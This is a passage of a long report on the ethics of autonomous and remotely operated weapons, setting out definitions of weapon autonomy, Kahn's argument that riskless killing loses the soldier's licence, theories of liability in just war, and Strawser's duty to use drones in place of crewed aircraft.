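# Human-Operated and Autonomous Weapons: Does the Ethical Difference Lie in the Machine or Only in Its Moral Status?

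## What separates a human-operated weapon from an autonomous one?

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. With a human-operated weapon, a person selects the target and decides to fire, whether from beside the weapon or from another country. Armed forces have had autonomous weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles or destroy radars. Public debate about them began around 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued its first policy on the subject and human rights groups started campaigning for a ban.

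By then, a second argument had already begun about armed drones whose pilots sit thousands of kilometres from the people they kill. Critics of the drones complained that the pilot runs no risk, while critics of autonomous weapons complain that no person decides on the killing. These complaints are often made together because a machine that fires on its own usually has nobody aboard. But the complaint about drones concerns operator risk, which is the physical danger to the person using a weapon. The complaint about autonomous weapons concerns the firing mechanism, which is how a target is selected and force released, either by a person's decision at the time or by the machine after a person has activated it.

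### From the rifle to the loitering munition

A soldier with a rifle picks a target, aims and pulls the trigger, usually within range of somebody who can shoot back. A bomber's crew is farther from the people below but still has to fly over or near enemy territory. On the night of 2 April 2026, the United States lost an F-15E, a two-seat strike aircraft, in combat over Iran. Rescuing its crew took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

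A remotely operated weapon is a human-operated weapon whose operator is somewhere else. American crews at bases in Nevada flew Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan and Iraq by satellite link. They watched the video, chose a target and fired the missile, much as a crew in a cockpit would. Such weapons are "unmanned" only in that nobody is inside them. Both sides in the war in Ukraine rely on first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target while wearing goggles that show the drone's camera feed. According to CSIS, a single hit by one of these drones involves three to six people: the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides to strike.

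Machines can take over much of this work without choosing the target. A soldier chooses a particular tank, locks a "fire-and-forget" missile onto it, launches the missile and runs for cover while the missile tracks the tank and steers itself. US policy calls such weapons semi-autonomous, and Human Rights Watch (2023), in a review of that policy, puts remotely operated armed drones in the same class. Both are human-operated in the sense given above, since a person selects what they hit.

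The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many navies mount on warships, goes further. Once the crew has switched it to automatic mode, it searches the sky, works out from speed and course whether an approaching object is a threat, and opens fire. A sailor can watch and stop it, but has little time to do so. The gun has a range of only a couple of kilometres, and an anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about seven seconds.

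The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that dates from around 1990, operates without a person watching over it. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that can circle over an area and wait. Its crew launches it towards a region where they expect enemy air defences, and it searches for radar signals that match the types stored in its memory. When it detects one, it dives on the transmitter and explodes, without anyone having chosen that particular radar as the target.

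More general autonomous weapons are being developed. CSIS describes a drone that takes a goal from its user, then plans its own route, navigates without satellite signals, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. CSIS says that no country has fielded a drone that does all of this on its own, though Russia's V2U comes closest, and that software for recognising targets or helping with navigation is already routine in Ukraine. The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon require much less than this full set of abilities, and the Harpy easily meets them.

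### Two definitions of autonomy

In a 2021 position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, defined autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates or launches such a weapon, it triggers its own strike when its sensor data match a generalised "target profile", such as the signal of a type of radar or the heat and shape of a type of vehicle. The person therefore does not know exactly which object it will hit, or exactly when and where. The ICRC accepts that this definition makes a landmine a crude autonomous weapon, with the weight of a footstep as its target profile.

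The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" here means attack. A weapon with a human supervisor who can break off the attack, such as the Phalanx in automatic mode, still counts as autonomous because it needs no further input to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Writers on the subject often describe the human as "in the loop" (semi-autonomous weapons), "on the loop" (supervised autonomous weapons) or "out of the loop" (unsupervised ones).

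The two definitions agree on nearly everything that matters for the ethics, though the directive excludes mines, unguided munitions and cyber weapons. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has explained that what is "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment does not require manual control.

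Both definitions depend on what the human does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. CSIS makes this point about the directive, calling its test functional rather than physical. The ICRC's definition covers landmines, even though they are very simple weapons. A drone with the newest image-recognition software is still human-operated as long as a person picks each target.

Both texts depend mainly on the word "select", which is less definite than it looks. The people who launch a Harpy choose a kind of target, an area, and a stretch of time, but not which radar it will attack, if any. A rifleman chooses a particular man to shoot now, and a soldier with a guided missile chooses a particular tank to hit within the next minute or so. A human decision lies behind the use of all three weapons, but they differ in how much that decision leaves to the machine. This is a matter of degree, so there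 will be borderline cases. A munition that a soldier sends against "the vehicles in that field" might fall on either side, depending on whether the soldier means a specific group of vehicles he has seen or whatever vehicles are there when it arrives.

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that governments have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons either. According to a July 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, writers and officials routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons, which could lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy them.

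That article was responding to a pending change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year afterwards. The memorandum contains no new definition of an autonomous weapon, but it calls for military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. In mid-August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still showed the text of 25 January 2023, which is quoted above, as current. It is unclear whether the department has issued a replacement since.

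Commentators disagree about what the update should do. Just Security favors tighter definitions without wholesale rewriting. CSIS proposes that the definition cover the software that commands a drone or missile, as well as the drone or missile itself. Suppose one program sorted the sensor data and assigned targets to a hundred simple drones, with no person approving the list. Under the CSIS proposal, the program would be an autonomous weapon, even though it contains no explosive and none of the drones chooses a target. This also matters for the ethical question, because it makes it unclear which object we are judging when we call a weapon autonomous.

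### Danger and decision as separate variables

The table below sorts some familiar weapons by operator risk and by firing mechanism to keep the two distinct, though no army or treaty classifies weapons this way.

| | A person fires | The machine fires |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator in danger** | Rifle; piloted aircraft; drone whose pilot works near the Ukrainian front | Automatic close-in gun on a crewed warship |
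| **Operator safe** | Drone whose pilot sits on another continent | Radar-hunting loitering munition such as the Harpy |

The drone appears twice in the left-hand column. A pilot in Nevada and a pilot in a cellar in eastern Ukraine both watch a screen, guide an aircraft from a distance and decide when to strike. Remote operation can make an operator safe, but often it only moves the operator back a few kilometres. A small first-person-view drone has a short range, so its pilot has to work within reach of enemy artillery and drones, and each side hunts the other's pilots.

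The warship's gun is the least familiar combination, but it is a clear case of a weapon that fires by itself while its users risk death. The gun makes the sailors safer, but it protects only the ship that carries it, so anyone who uses it must be aboard when the missile comes. Directive 3000.09 covers such combinations because the Department of Defense applies it to autonomous functions in armed platforms generally, including those with operators on board.

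Operator safety and autonomy can therefore each occur without the other. The operator of the drone flown from Nevada is safe even though the drone has no autonomy, and the crew of the ship with the autonomous gun is in mortal danger. In practice the two tend to arrive together, partly for a technical reason. CSIS approvingly describes armies pulling people back from the fighting, first to remote-control stations and eventually to a supervising role. Once the operator has left, the weapon depends on a radio link, which jamming, distance or a hill can cut. An autonomous weapon can keep working without that link. The wish to protect soldiers thus creates a demand for autonomy, which may be why people so often treat the two changes as one.

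If these are two separate changes, an argument against one need not apply to the other. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill from complete safety can object on that ground to the Nevada drone but not to the ship's Phalanx gun. Someone who thinks that only a human being should decide to kill can object to the Phalanx but not to the drone, at least if the Phalanx fires on an aircraft with a pilot in it. The table also suggests a way to test a moral reaction, by holding one variable fixed and changing the other. The real examples are imperfect tests, though, because most of the established weapons in the right-hand column attack objects, such as missiles and radars, while those on the left are routinely used against people. A reader who feels easier about the Phalanx than about the Nevada drone may be responding to that difference.

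A machine's place in the table can also change with how people use it. Sailors can take the Phalanx out of automatic mode and give the order to fire themselves. A drone moves from the safe row to the dangerous one if its pilot moves closer to the front.

### The vocabulary of just war

Most arguments about these weapons use the terms of just war theory, which holds that war is sometimes morally permissible, within limits. The theory has two sets of rules. *Jus ad bellum* covers whether a state may go to war, including whether it has a just cause, such as defence against invasion, and whether war is a last resort. *Jus in bello* covers conduct once the war has begun. It forbids soldiers to target civilians or to cause them incidental harm out of proportion to the military gain. A country can satisfy one set and break the other, as when it fights in self-defence but bombs a hospital.

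Killing is ordinarily a grave wrong, so the theory has to explain why killing an enemy soldier need not be. Many philosophers appeal to liability. A person is liable to be killed if, through conduct or role, they have lost the right not to be killed, so killing them does not wrong them. If a man attacks a stranger with an axe, and the stranger can survive only by killing him, the stranger does not wrong the attacker by doing so, but would wrong a bystander by using them as a shield. Liability is narrower than guilt or desert. It does not mean that the attacker ought to die, and killing him would be wrong if the stranger could stay safe by shutting a door.

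Philosophers disagree about how soldiers become liable. According to the moral equality of combatants, soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill each other, whichever side's cause is just. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the best-known modern statement of this view, which matches the law in giving an invader's soldiers and a defender's soldiers the same permissions. Jeff McMahan and other critics answer that a soldier who resists a wrongful invasion has done nothing to lose the right to life, just as the stranger doesn't lose it by hitting back at the man with the axe. The dispute predates drones, but it bears on operator risk because some defenders of the soldier's right to kill base it on the danger that soldiers pose to one another.

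### The machine and its moral status

In this report, the nature of the machine means the weapon's construction and the function its makers designed it to perform. Its moral status means how we ought to judge the weapon and its use. Philosophers more often use "moral status" for a different question, whether a being, such as an animal, is owed moral concern for its own sake.

Philosophers also distinguish intrinsic properties, which a thing has in itself, from relational ones, which it has only through its relation to other things or people. A house key's weight and pattern of teeth are intrinsic, while being the key to your front door is relational. If you change the lock, the key stops being the key to your door, although the key itself hasn't changed. Relational properties can matter a great deal, both morally and practically. It matters whether a key is in your pocket or an exact copy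 is in a burglar's, even though the two keys are physically identical.

The two distinctions do not match exactly. A weapon's construction is intrinsic, or close to it, but its function is harder to classify. A weapon has a designed purpose only if somebody had that purpose in mind, and that is a fact about the designer as well as the weapon. A weapon's nature, as defined here, may therefore be partly relational.

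For both operator risk and the firing mechanism, we can ask whether the difference matters morally and, if it does, whether it makes the weapon a different kind of thing or changes only how we should judge it and what people do with it. The answers could differ between the two. Negotiators at the treaty talks of November 2026 had to face this question in practice, because a law can prohibit either a kind of machine or a way of using one. If it could be wrong to use one of two physically identical machines but not the other, an inspector could not tell which was which by taking them apart.

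## Does the right to kill in war depend on being at risk?

The complaint that drone pilots kill in safety can be about whether they have the right to kill at all, as well as about fairness. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), Yale law professor Paul Kahn argued that soldiers may kill each other only because they endanger each other, and that an army that puts itself out of danger loses the right to kill as soldiers do. His argument predates most drone strikes. In 1999, NATO had fought Serbia over Kosovo from the air, and Sebastian Kaempf notes in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* that this was the first American war in which enemy fire killed no American.

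### From mutual danger to policing

In steps, Kahn's reasoning runs as follows.

1. Soldiers usually bear no personal guilt for the war they fight in, so guilt cannot explain why others may kill them.
2. Self-defence explains it. Each soldier may kill the enemy's soldiers because they put him in danger, and they may kill him for the same reason.
3. A force that the enemy cannot endanger is not defending itself against anything.
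4. Its members therefore lack the soldier's permission to kill.
5. If they are to use force at all, they need a different licence, that of the police, which comes with stricter rules.

Step 1 applies the moral equality of combatants. An infantryman did not start the war and may have had little choice about joining it, so he has done nothing to deserve death. Yet his enemies are permitted to shoot him on sight, and that permission needs a justification.

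Step 2 explains the permission to kill in war by reciprocity of risk, meaning that each side's fighters expose themselves to being killed by the other's. Kaempf, who adopts Kahn's reasoning, points out that this also explains why soldiers may not deliberately kill civilians or prisoners, who do not endanger them. The view is attractive because one principle yields both the permission and its limit. But the principle also restricts attacks on enemy soldiers, which armies may not like. If enemy soldiers stop being a threat, Kahn wrote, "they are no more appropriate targets than non-combatants".

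That line appears in the fullest philosophical discussion of the argument, Robert Mark Simpson's *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry* (2015). The paper also explains what a change to policing would involve. In war, soldiers may attack any enemy combatant, even one who threatens nobody at that moment, so a pilot may bomb a barracks at night. Police may use violence only against people they reasonably suspect of wrongdoing, and may kill only to stop an imminent threat to life. They aim to arrest people and bring them to trial. Kahn added that policing needs different institutions to control the decision to use force, as well as different rules for the people who use it.

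Commanders have always wanted to hurt the enemy without being hurt, and no one expects otherwise. Paradoxically, if Kahn is right, complete success would end their soldiers' right to kill, though partial success would not. Kaempf finds a further irony in the American case. After Vietnam the United States rebuilt its forces to keep its own casualties low, and over the same decades it took more care to follow the laws of war. It was obeying the rules more closely while removing the condition that, in his view, justifies killing under them.

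Kaempf sees two ways the United States could resolve this problem. It could expose its soldiers to more danger, or it could fight without killing, either by using weapons that only disable equipment or by arresting its opponents. He doubts that American leaders would accept more danger, and he leaves open whether armies could win wars without killing.

### Why policing may not be available

Simpson has some sympathy with Kahn's argument but thinks it fails at step 5. He imagines a conflict between a Superpower and an Underdog, an opponent with far weaker weapons. Suppose the Underdog is the aggressor, and its troops have gathered in a camp near the Superpower's border but have not yet attacked. An army at war could bomb the camp, but police could not, just as they could not blow up a house because everyone inside was planning a killing spree. Under the rules of policing, the Superpower would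 have to wait for the attack or send people to arrest the troops.

Either choice puts the Superpower's personnel back in danger. Simpson observes that they were safe only because their side was using its superior weapons to hold the enemy down from a distance. Once they enter the camp to make arrests, the Underdog's soldiers can shoot them, and experience suggests that many would rather fight a hopeless battle than submit. Kahn's conclusion is therefore unstable, because it requires the Superpower to stop fighting on the grounds that it is safe, and stopping removes that safety. More people might die on both sides than if it had bombed the camp. Simpson calls the demand "almost perverse" when the Underdog started the war.

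He also notes that the language of policing can make the stronger side look better than it is. If the Superpower is the aggressor, its soldiers have no right to use any force, and calling them police and their opponents criminals gets the situation backwards.

Simpson's objection depends on current technology. He considers armour and life-support systems, like those the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has worked towards, that might one day make a soldier on the ground very hard to kill. Troops with such equipment could arrest people at little risk to themselves, and the objection would no longer hold. Drones, which made Kahn's argument famous, are poorly suited to carrying out his remedy because they can kill people but cannot take them into custody.

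### A kind of killing that is neither war nor law enforcement

In "Imagining Warfare" (2013), Kahn gave up his earlier idea that riskless killing turns into policing and argued that killing by drone is neither war nor law enforcement. Traditionally, a state may kill an enemy in battle but may not punish him merely for fighting, and it may punish a criminal but may not simply kill him. In a targeted drone strike, officials pick someone by name for what he has done or may do, as they would a criminal, and then kill him without arrest or trial, as they would an enemy. Kahn compared the practice to states making their opponents disappear.

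On this account, the activity has changed. The device hardly matters, since an air force could use the same drone and missile to support infantry under fire, and that would be ordinary war. It is less clear how much the absence of risk to the operator matters. Commandos who fly in by helicopter to shoot a man on a target list in his bedroom are in great danger, but they too kill a named individual without trying to arrest him. If we object to the killing because the target is named and gets no trial, the commandos' danger does not answer that objection.

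Christian Enemark, a scholar of international relations, gives risk more weight. In his book *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* he argued that, without mutual risk, it is hard to say what morally separates war from other violence. He also made the separate claim that safety undermines the soldier's virtue. In *The Enduring Problem of 'Grey' Drone Violence* (2021), he wrote that successive American administrations had been unwilling or unable to classify strikes outside war zones as either war or law enforcement, each of which has internationally agreed rules. The vagueness was convenient because neither set of rules then clearly covered the strikes.

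Enemark's complaint about convenience seems right, whether or not Kahn's theory is. A government that kills people should say which rules it is following. But international law identifies an armed conflict by criteria such as the intensity of the violence and the organisation of the parties, not by whether both sides are losing people. Even if we all agreed that a one-sided campaign should not be called a war, to judge the killing morally we would still need to know whether its targets had lost their right not to be killed.

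### The naked soldier, the sniper and the gunner

Step 3 refers to "a force" that faces no danger, and it matters a great deal whether danger is assessed for a single soldier, over a battle or over an entire war. In his memoir of the First World War, Robert Graves recalled watching through a telescopic sight as a German soldier took a bath about 700 yards away. Graves did not like the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man.

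Michael Walzer discussed this and similar "naked soldier" cases in *Just and Unjust Wars* and concluded, uncomfortably, that the sergeant had the right to fire. As Gabriella Blum explains in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* (2010), Walzer thinks that a soldier has let himself "be made into a dangerous man", and that soldiers are dangerous as a class even when one of them, like the German in his bath, is harmless at the time. The law also allows soldiers to be attacked while they are asleep, retreating or swimming. In 1993 Bosnian Serb forces fired mortars at Bosnian soldiers who were playing football and hit civilian spectators as well. The international tribunal convicted the commanders of harming the civilians but found nothing unlawful in the attack on the players.

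If Kahn's argument applied minute by minute, the sergeant would have had no right to fire, since the bather was no danger to him. Nor would a gun crew have any right to shell a position from beyond the range of the enemy's guns. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) compares drones to long-range artillery and cruise missiles in reply to people who feel that killing by drone is uniquely unfair or disrespectful. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who objects only to drones. Someone who also objects to artillery can accept the comparison and keep their objection, but it then applies to most of modern warfare, and very few of Kahn's readers would go that far.

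Defenders therefore apply the argument at a larger scale. Kaempf concedes that wars have hardly ever been perfectly even and that each side always tries to gain an advantage. His test is whether both sides are still fighting in self-defence at the strategic level. Neil Renic's book *Asymmetric Killing* (2020) develops this version of the argument. It focuses on violence by a party that faces almost no physical risk anywhere in the conflict zone, and compares military sniping, bombing from crewed aircraft, and American campaigns that rely on drones alone.

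Snipers and bomber crews have often killed people who could not hit back, but the wars they fought in endangered them and their comrades. Graves's sergeant might have been killed by shellfire the same afternoon. More than 55,000 airmen of Britain's Bomber Command died in the Second World War, though many of the people they bombed could not shoot at them. When a state uses only drones and has no troops in the area, the people it attacks may have no one within reach to fight.

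Renic's version avoids the absurd results about baths and artillery, but it implies something odd about weapons. A pilot in Nevada might fire the same type of missile from the same Reaper on two days, on Monday in a province where American infantry are fighting and on Tuesday in a country where there are none. The pilot is equally safe on both days. If reciprocity across the conflict is what counts, the pilot may have a soldier's licence to kill on Monday but not on Tuesday, because of where other people are. The moral status of the weapon would then depend on a relational property that even the pilot could not discover by looking at the machine or the target.

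That might be the correct result, since relational properties often matter, but it suggests an awkward remedy. If the trouble is that no American is in danger, the government could fix it by stationing a platoon in the country and letting the enemy shoot at the soldiers. This seems unlikely to make Tuesday's killing right if it had been wrong before. Renic could answer that a token platoon does not make a real contest, but then he needs to say how much danger a real contest requires. Kaempf raises the same question when he asks how much asymmetry is too much, but he does not answer it.

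No actual campaign has been entirely free of risk for the stronger side. Henriksen and Ringsmose (2015), who trace much of the unease about drones to Kahn's paradox, point out that a drone programme still needs local agents and spotters on the ground, as well as air bases near the area of operations. In the Kosovo campaign, the enemy killed no NATO pilots, but they were still at risk. Serbian air defences shot down two American aircraft, and rescuers recovered both pilots.

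The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing* takes a harder line and accuses Renic of conflating asymmetry with moral wrongness. One of Kaempf's historical examples shows how easily this can happen. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns killed 11,000 Sudanese fighters and lost 48 of its own. Kaempf calls it a battle without reciprocity and says it raised no question for the just war thinkers of the time because Europeans did not apply their rules to people they considered savages. Omdurman is repellent, but the British were there to conquer the country. If a town's defenders used the same guns to stop an army that had come to massacre everyone in it, and killed as many while losing as few, it would be much harder to say that they did wrong.

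### Where liability comes from

The example of the town's defenders also shows the main weakness of the argument, which is in step 2. Suppose one defender stands on a high wall, out of reach of any enemy weapon, while the people below are about to die. On a strict reading of Kahn, he may not shoot, because he is not defending himself. But the ordinary morality of self-defence, on which Kahn's argument relies, has always included defending other people. A police marksman on a roof may shoot a gunman in a school without first putting himself at risk.

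A person can be liable to be killed because he threatens someone, even if he poses no threat to the person who kills him. In the war that prompted Kahn's worry, Serbian troops could do little to NATO's bombers, but they could do great harm to the Albanian villagers they were driving from their homes, and NATO's stated purpose was to protect those villagers. Similarly, a drone pilot in Nevada who fires at men attacking a convoy of allied soldiers is defending the soldiers, even though he is not defending himself.

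Jeff McMahan goes further and denies that posing a threat is enough to make someone liable. In *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2006), he describes a villain much like the man with the axe, whose victim survives the first blow and hits back. The villain is now in danger too, but he plainly does not gain a right to kill his victim in self-defence. McMahan concludes that liability comes from moral responsibility for an unjust threat.

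The case of the marksman shows that being in danger is not necessary for having the right to kill, and the case of the villain shows that it is not sufficient. Mutual risk therefore has very little bearing on who has that right. If McMahan is right, a drone pilot in Nevada who kills in a just cause may do no wrong to his target, while an infantryman who invades a peaceful neighbour wrongs every defender he kills, however bravely he risks his own life.

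The table sets out where Kahn's argument breaks down on the main theories of what makes a soldier liable.

| What makes an enemy soldier liable | Step that fails | May someone who is safe kill him? |
|---|---|---|
| He endangers the person who kills him (Kahn) | None | No |
| He endangers somebody | Step 2, because defending others also counts | Yes, while he threatens anyone |
| He belongs to a dangerous class (Walzer) | Step 2, because the danger need not be his own or present now | Yes, unless his whole side has become harmless |
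| He is responsible for an unjust threat (McMahan) | Steps 1 and 2 | Yes, if the killer's side has a just cause and the killing is necessary |

Renic's version does best under Walzer's theory. If soldiers are liable to attack because they belong to a dangerous class, the usual reason for treating every soldier as a threat would disappear once the class as a whole could no longer hurt anyone. The attacker would then need to show that each particular target was dangerous. But the class would have to be harmless to everybody, not just to the attacker, since an armed group that cannot hurt a drone pilot may still be able to plant a bomb in a market.

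All of the replacement theories have problems. Seth Lazar's *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, a review of McMahan's work, presents a dilemma about how much responsibility makes a person liable to be killed. If a little is enough, many civilians who vote for an unjust war or pay for it are also liable. If it takes a lot, many soldiers on the unjust side, who are frightened, ill-informed or conscripted, are not liable, and killing them wrongs them. Kahn's principle avoids this dilemma because it depends only on who is dangerous to whom. That simplicity makes the principle appealing, but it doesn't resolve the marksman and villain cases.

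Philosophers can worry about extreme asymmetry without accepting Kahn's principle. Simpson lists Uwe Steinhoff's "Killing Them Safely" (2013) among defences of the claim that great disparities narrow the right to kill. But *Virtues and Rules in War*, a recent paper on technologies that greatly reduce soldiers' risk, cites the same chapter for concerns different from Kahn's. The paper accepts that Maciej Zając gave good grounds in 2022 for rejecting the paradox, then examines whether such technologies disrupt military ethics in other ways. It describes the idea that mutual risk licenses killing as contentious but still widely held.

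### How much of a threat is left

Simpson thinks a version of the paradox arises even on McMahan's theory. As one side's technology improves, the other side's soldiers become less of a threat to it. At some point the threat from an unjust attacker is so slight that killing him is no longer justified, just as it would be wrong to shoot a man to stop him from throwing gravel at a tank. This seems correct, provided he poses little threat to anyone else. Killing him is unjustified because he is nearly harmless, and it would be unjustified even if the killer were in danger from some other source.

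Risk to the killer may still matter as evidence that the target is dangerous. A rifleman under fire has good reason to believe that the man firing at him is dangerous, while a drone pilot watching four men beside a truck has to infer that they are. Daniel Restrepo (2019), in *Naked Soldiers, Naked Terrorists, and the Justifiability of Drone Warfare*, argues that targeted killing relies on the logic that allows the sergeant to shoot the bather. He thinks killing a known individual is worse than killing an anonymous soldier, even though it may first look easier to justify. This is partly because the attackers may be wrong about who the target is, and partly because terrorists do not seem to pose a great enough danger. By contrast, a German in a First World War trench belonged to an army whose purpose nobody doubted.

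Blum proposes that the law keep its presumption that soldiers are lawful targets but allow facts to overturn it when a particular soldier poses no real threat. She would also require armies to capture or disable enemy soldiers instead of killing them whenever feasible. She points out that the law already distinguishes more carefully among objects than among soldiers. A tank on display in the Smithsonian is not a lawful target because it contributes nothing to military action, but a soldier guiding visitors around the exhibition is still a lawful target.

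Defenders of the present rule usually argue that soldiers in battle cannot stop to assess every individual. Blum accepts that her rule would require time, training and supervision, but she notes that armies already use sophisticated equipment to tell soldiers from civilians and could use it to tell threatening soldiers from harmless ones. Under her proposal, the bather might live even if Graves's sergeant was in mortal danger from the rest of the German army. Her test could therefore prohibit some of the killings that trouble Kahn's followers, but it depends on the threat the target poses rather than the risk the shooter faces.

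Overwhelming strength may also affect the decision to go to war. Jai Galliott, in *Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles and the Asymmetry Objection* (2012), argues that at a certain level of asymmetry the justification for resorting to war may disappear, leaving only some sort of policing action. On Simpson's account, this is because war must be a last resort, and a state with enormous advantages can usually find another way to right a wrong it has suffered. This is a useful warning, but it leaves room for important exceptions, since better aircraft do not guarantee that sanctions or negotiations will stop an opponent in time.

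Blum and Luban (2014), in *Unsatisfying Wars*, consider when a state that began fighting in justified self-defence must stop. They treat risk as a matter of degree. They argue that defensive war shifts risk from a state's own people onto others, and that the state may not keep shifting it until its own risk is close to zero. People who live alongside others have to bear some danger, as the citizens of any country live with some crime. A campaign against terrorists therefore has to end once the remaining risk is one that a state can legitimately ask its people to bear, even if further strikes would reduce it.

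The risk here is mainly to the population the war is meant to protect, and a state can misjudge it whether it uses infantry or drones. Still, Kahn's intuition is probably most useful here, because a state that loses no soldiers has less reason of its own to stop and may keep killing for smaller and smaller gains in safety. The objection should then be that the gains have become too small to justify the deaths, which would apply equally if the pilots were flying over the target.

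### The same verdict for both weapons

None of the five steps in Kahn's argument refers to who selects the target. If the argument is sound, using a drone flown from Nevada is wrong for the same reason as using an autonomous munition launched from the same safe distance: neither weapon exposes its user to the enemy. The abstract of *Virtues and Rules in War* likewise describes both drones and autonomous weapons as technologies that allow combatants to inflict harm without exposing themselves to it. Kahn's argument would not rule out all autonomous weapons, though, because sailors who switch their Phalanx gun to automatic mode are in danger themselves.

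Joshua Brand (2023), in *Why Reciprocity Prohibits Autonomous Weapons Systems in War*, argues specifically against autonomous weapons. If reciprocity meant only that each side's fighters are in danger, it would also rule out the Nevada drone, and it would permit the Phalanx. For reciprocity to rule out autonomous weapons but not remotely operated ones, it would have to mean something else, such as one human being recognizing another as the person he is about to kill.

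## Is there a duty to take the operator out of danger?

If soldiers can keep their right to kill while staying safe, their commanders are at least free to keep them safe, and the philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser argued that they are obliged to. His paper *Moral Predators* (2010) defends a duty to replace crewed aircraft with remotely operated ones whenever the drones can do a justified job about as well. Strawser had spent eight years on active duty in the US Air Force (UConn Today, *Zeroing in on Drones*), and his argument is about what officers owe the people they send out.

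### The principle of unnecessary risk

Strawser bases the duty on what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes in full. It applies to anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal. Other things being equal, whoever gives the order must choose a means that meets these conditions:

- it does not violate the demands of justice;
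- it does not make the world worse;
- it does not expose the subordinate to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in some way that no safer means could.

Outside war, hardly anyone would dispute this duty. 1000-Word Philosophy gives the example of a police department that owns a bomb-disposal robot but sends an officer to defuse a bomb instead. The officer may be brave and willing, but if the robot would do equally well, putting the officer in danger achieves nothing.

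Strawser applies the principle to drones by adding the factual claim that remotely operated aircraft protect their pilots and can often fly the same missions as crewed aircraft. He concludes that in any just action, a military that can use a drone in place of a crewed aircraft "without a significant loss of capability" must do so. He sees drones as the latest step in a long history of protecting fighters by moving them farther from their enemies.

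The duty holds only "other things being equal", so strong enough opposing reasons can override it, and "good goal" restricts it to justified acts in a just war. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) similarly argues that an obligation to remove soldiers from danger is less compelling when their orders serve an unjust objective. An invading commander has no duty to bomb by drone, because he is obliged not to bomb at all. Still, it would be odd if he could be careless with his conscripts' lives. If he sends them in on foot when he could have used a machine, he seems to wrong them as well as the people they attack. Strawser's principle does not cover that wrong to the conscripts.

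The restriction to just causes also explains Strawser's answer to the charge that drones are unfair. *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), a blog post, reports his view that a soldier with a just cause doesn't owe it to an unjust opponent to accept any minimum level of risk. This answer doesn't defend a drone pilot whose cause is unjust. In most wars, both governments believe or at least claim that their cause is just, so both will think that the duty to take operators out of danger applies to them.

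### One strike by jet or by drone

Suppose a country is defending itself against an invasion, and an enemy truck is carrying a rocket launcher towards a hill from which it can hit a town. The commander has a jet and a drone that carry the same missile. The jet's pilot would have a one-in-two-hundred chance of dying on the mission, and the drone's pilot would have none. The two aircraft are equally likely to hit the truck and equally dangerous to other people on the road. By Strawser's principle, the commander must send the drone. Using the jet would risk the pilot's life for no benefit, and two hundred such missions would kill one pilot on average.

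The duty lapses if the case changes in certain ways. If the drone is an hour away and the truck will reach the hill in twenty minutes, only the jet can save the town, so the pilot's risk now serves a purpose. The same is true if the enemy is jamming the drone's radio link. If the drone's camera could not distinguish the truck from a bus, using the drone might be unjust, though whether drones endanger civilians more than jets do is a separate question. And if the truck belongs to people defending their country against the commander's own invasion, neither aircraft may attack it.

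Strawser allowed another exception, which he should have left out according to the 2024 review. Some people say that local populations regard drones as cowardly, and that using them loses the battle for "hearts and minds". His first response was "So be it", but he then conceded that armies should not use drones if studies proved the effect. The concession does follow from his principle. If the goal includes winning people's support, and crewed aircraft win more of it, then putting a pilot at risk helps achieve the goal in a way that using a drone cannot. The duty then depends partly on what people think of drones, even if they are mistaken. Olsthoorn cites journalists who found that people in parts of Pakistan did consider drones dishonourable and cowardly.

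In all these variations, the commander is choosing how to carry out an attack. The principle gives no reason to attack in the first place. This matters for the Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman's defence of drones, which relies on comparing them with other weapons. Statman argues that the real alternative to using drones against Hamas or al-Qaeda is to use tanks, helicopters and other less precise weapons, which would kill more bystanders. He adds that drones protect a country's own soldiers, cost less than crewed aircraft, and may persuade an enemy to back down before a full-scale war begins. Like Strawser, he thinks countries should expose their soldiers to the lowest possible risk.

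Statman also rejects any argument against drones that would equally condemn weapons that everyone but pacifists accepts, such as artillery and cruise missiles. This test is less effective when a government would not have attacked at all without a drone. Olsthoorn points out that drones can kill people in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, where sending crewed aircraft was out of the question. Compared with no attack, a drone strike adds civilian deaths. Statman could correctly reply that a wrongful drone strike would be just as wrong with a jet, but if nobody would have sent the jet, the drone still made the wrongful strike possible.

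### Where Strawser stops

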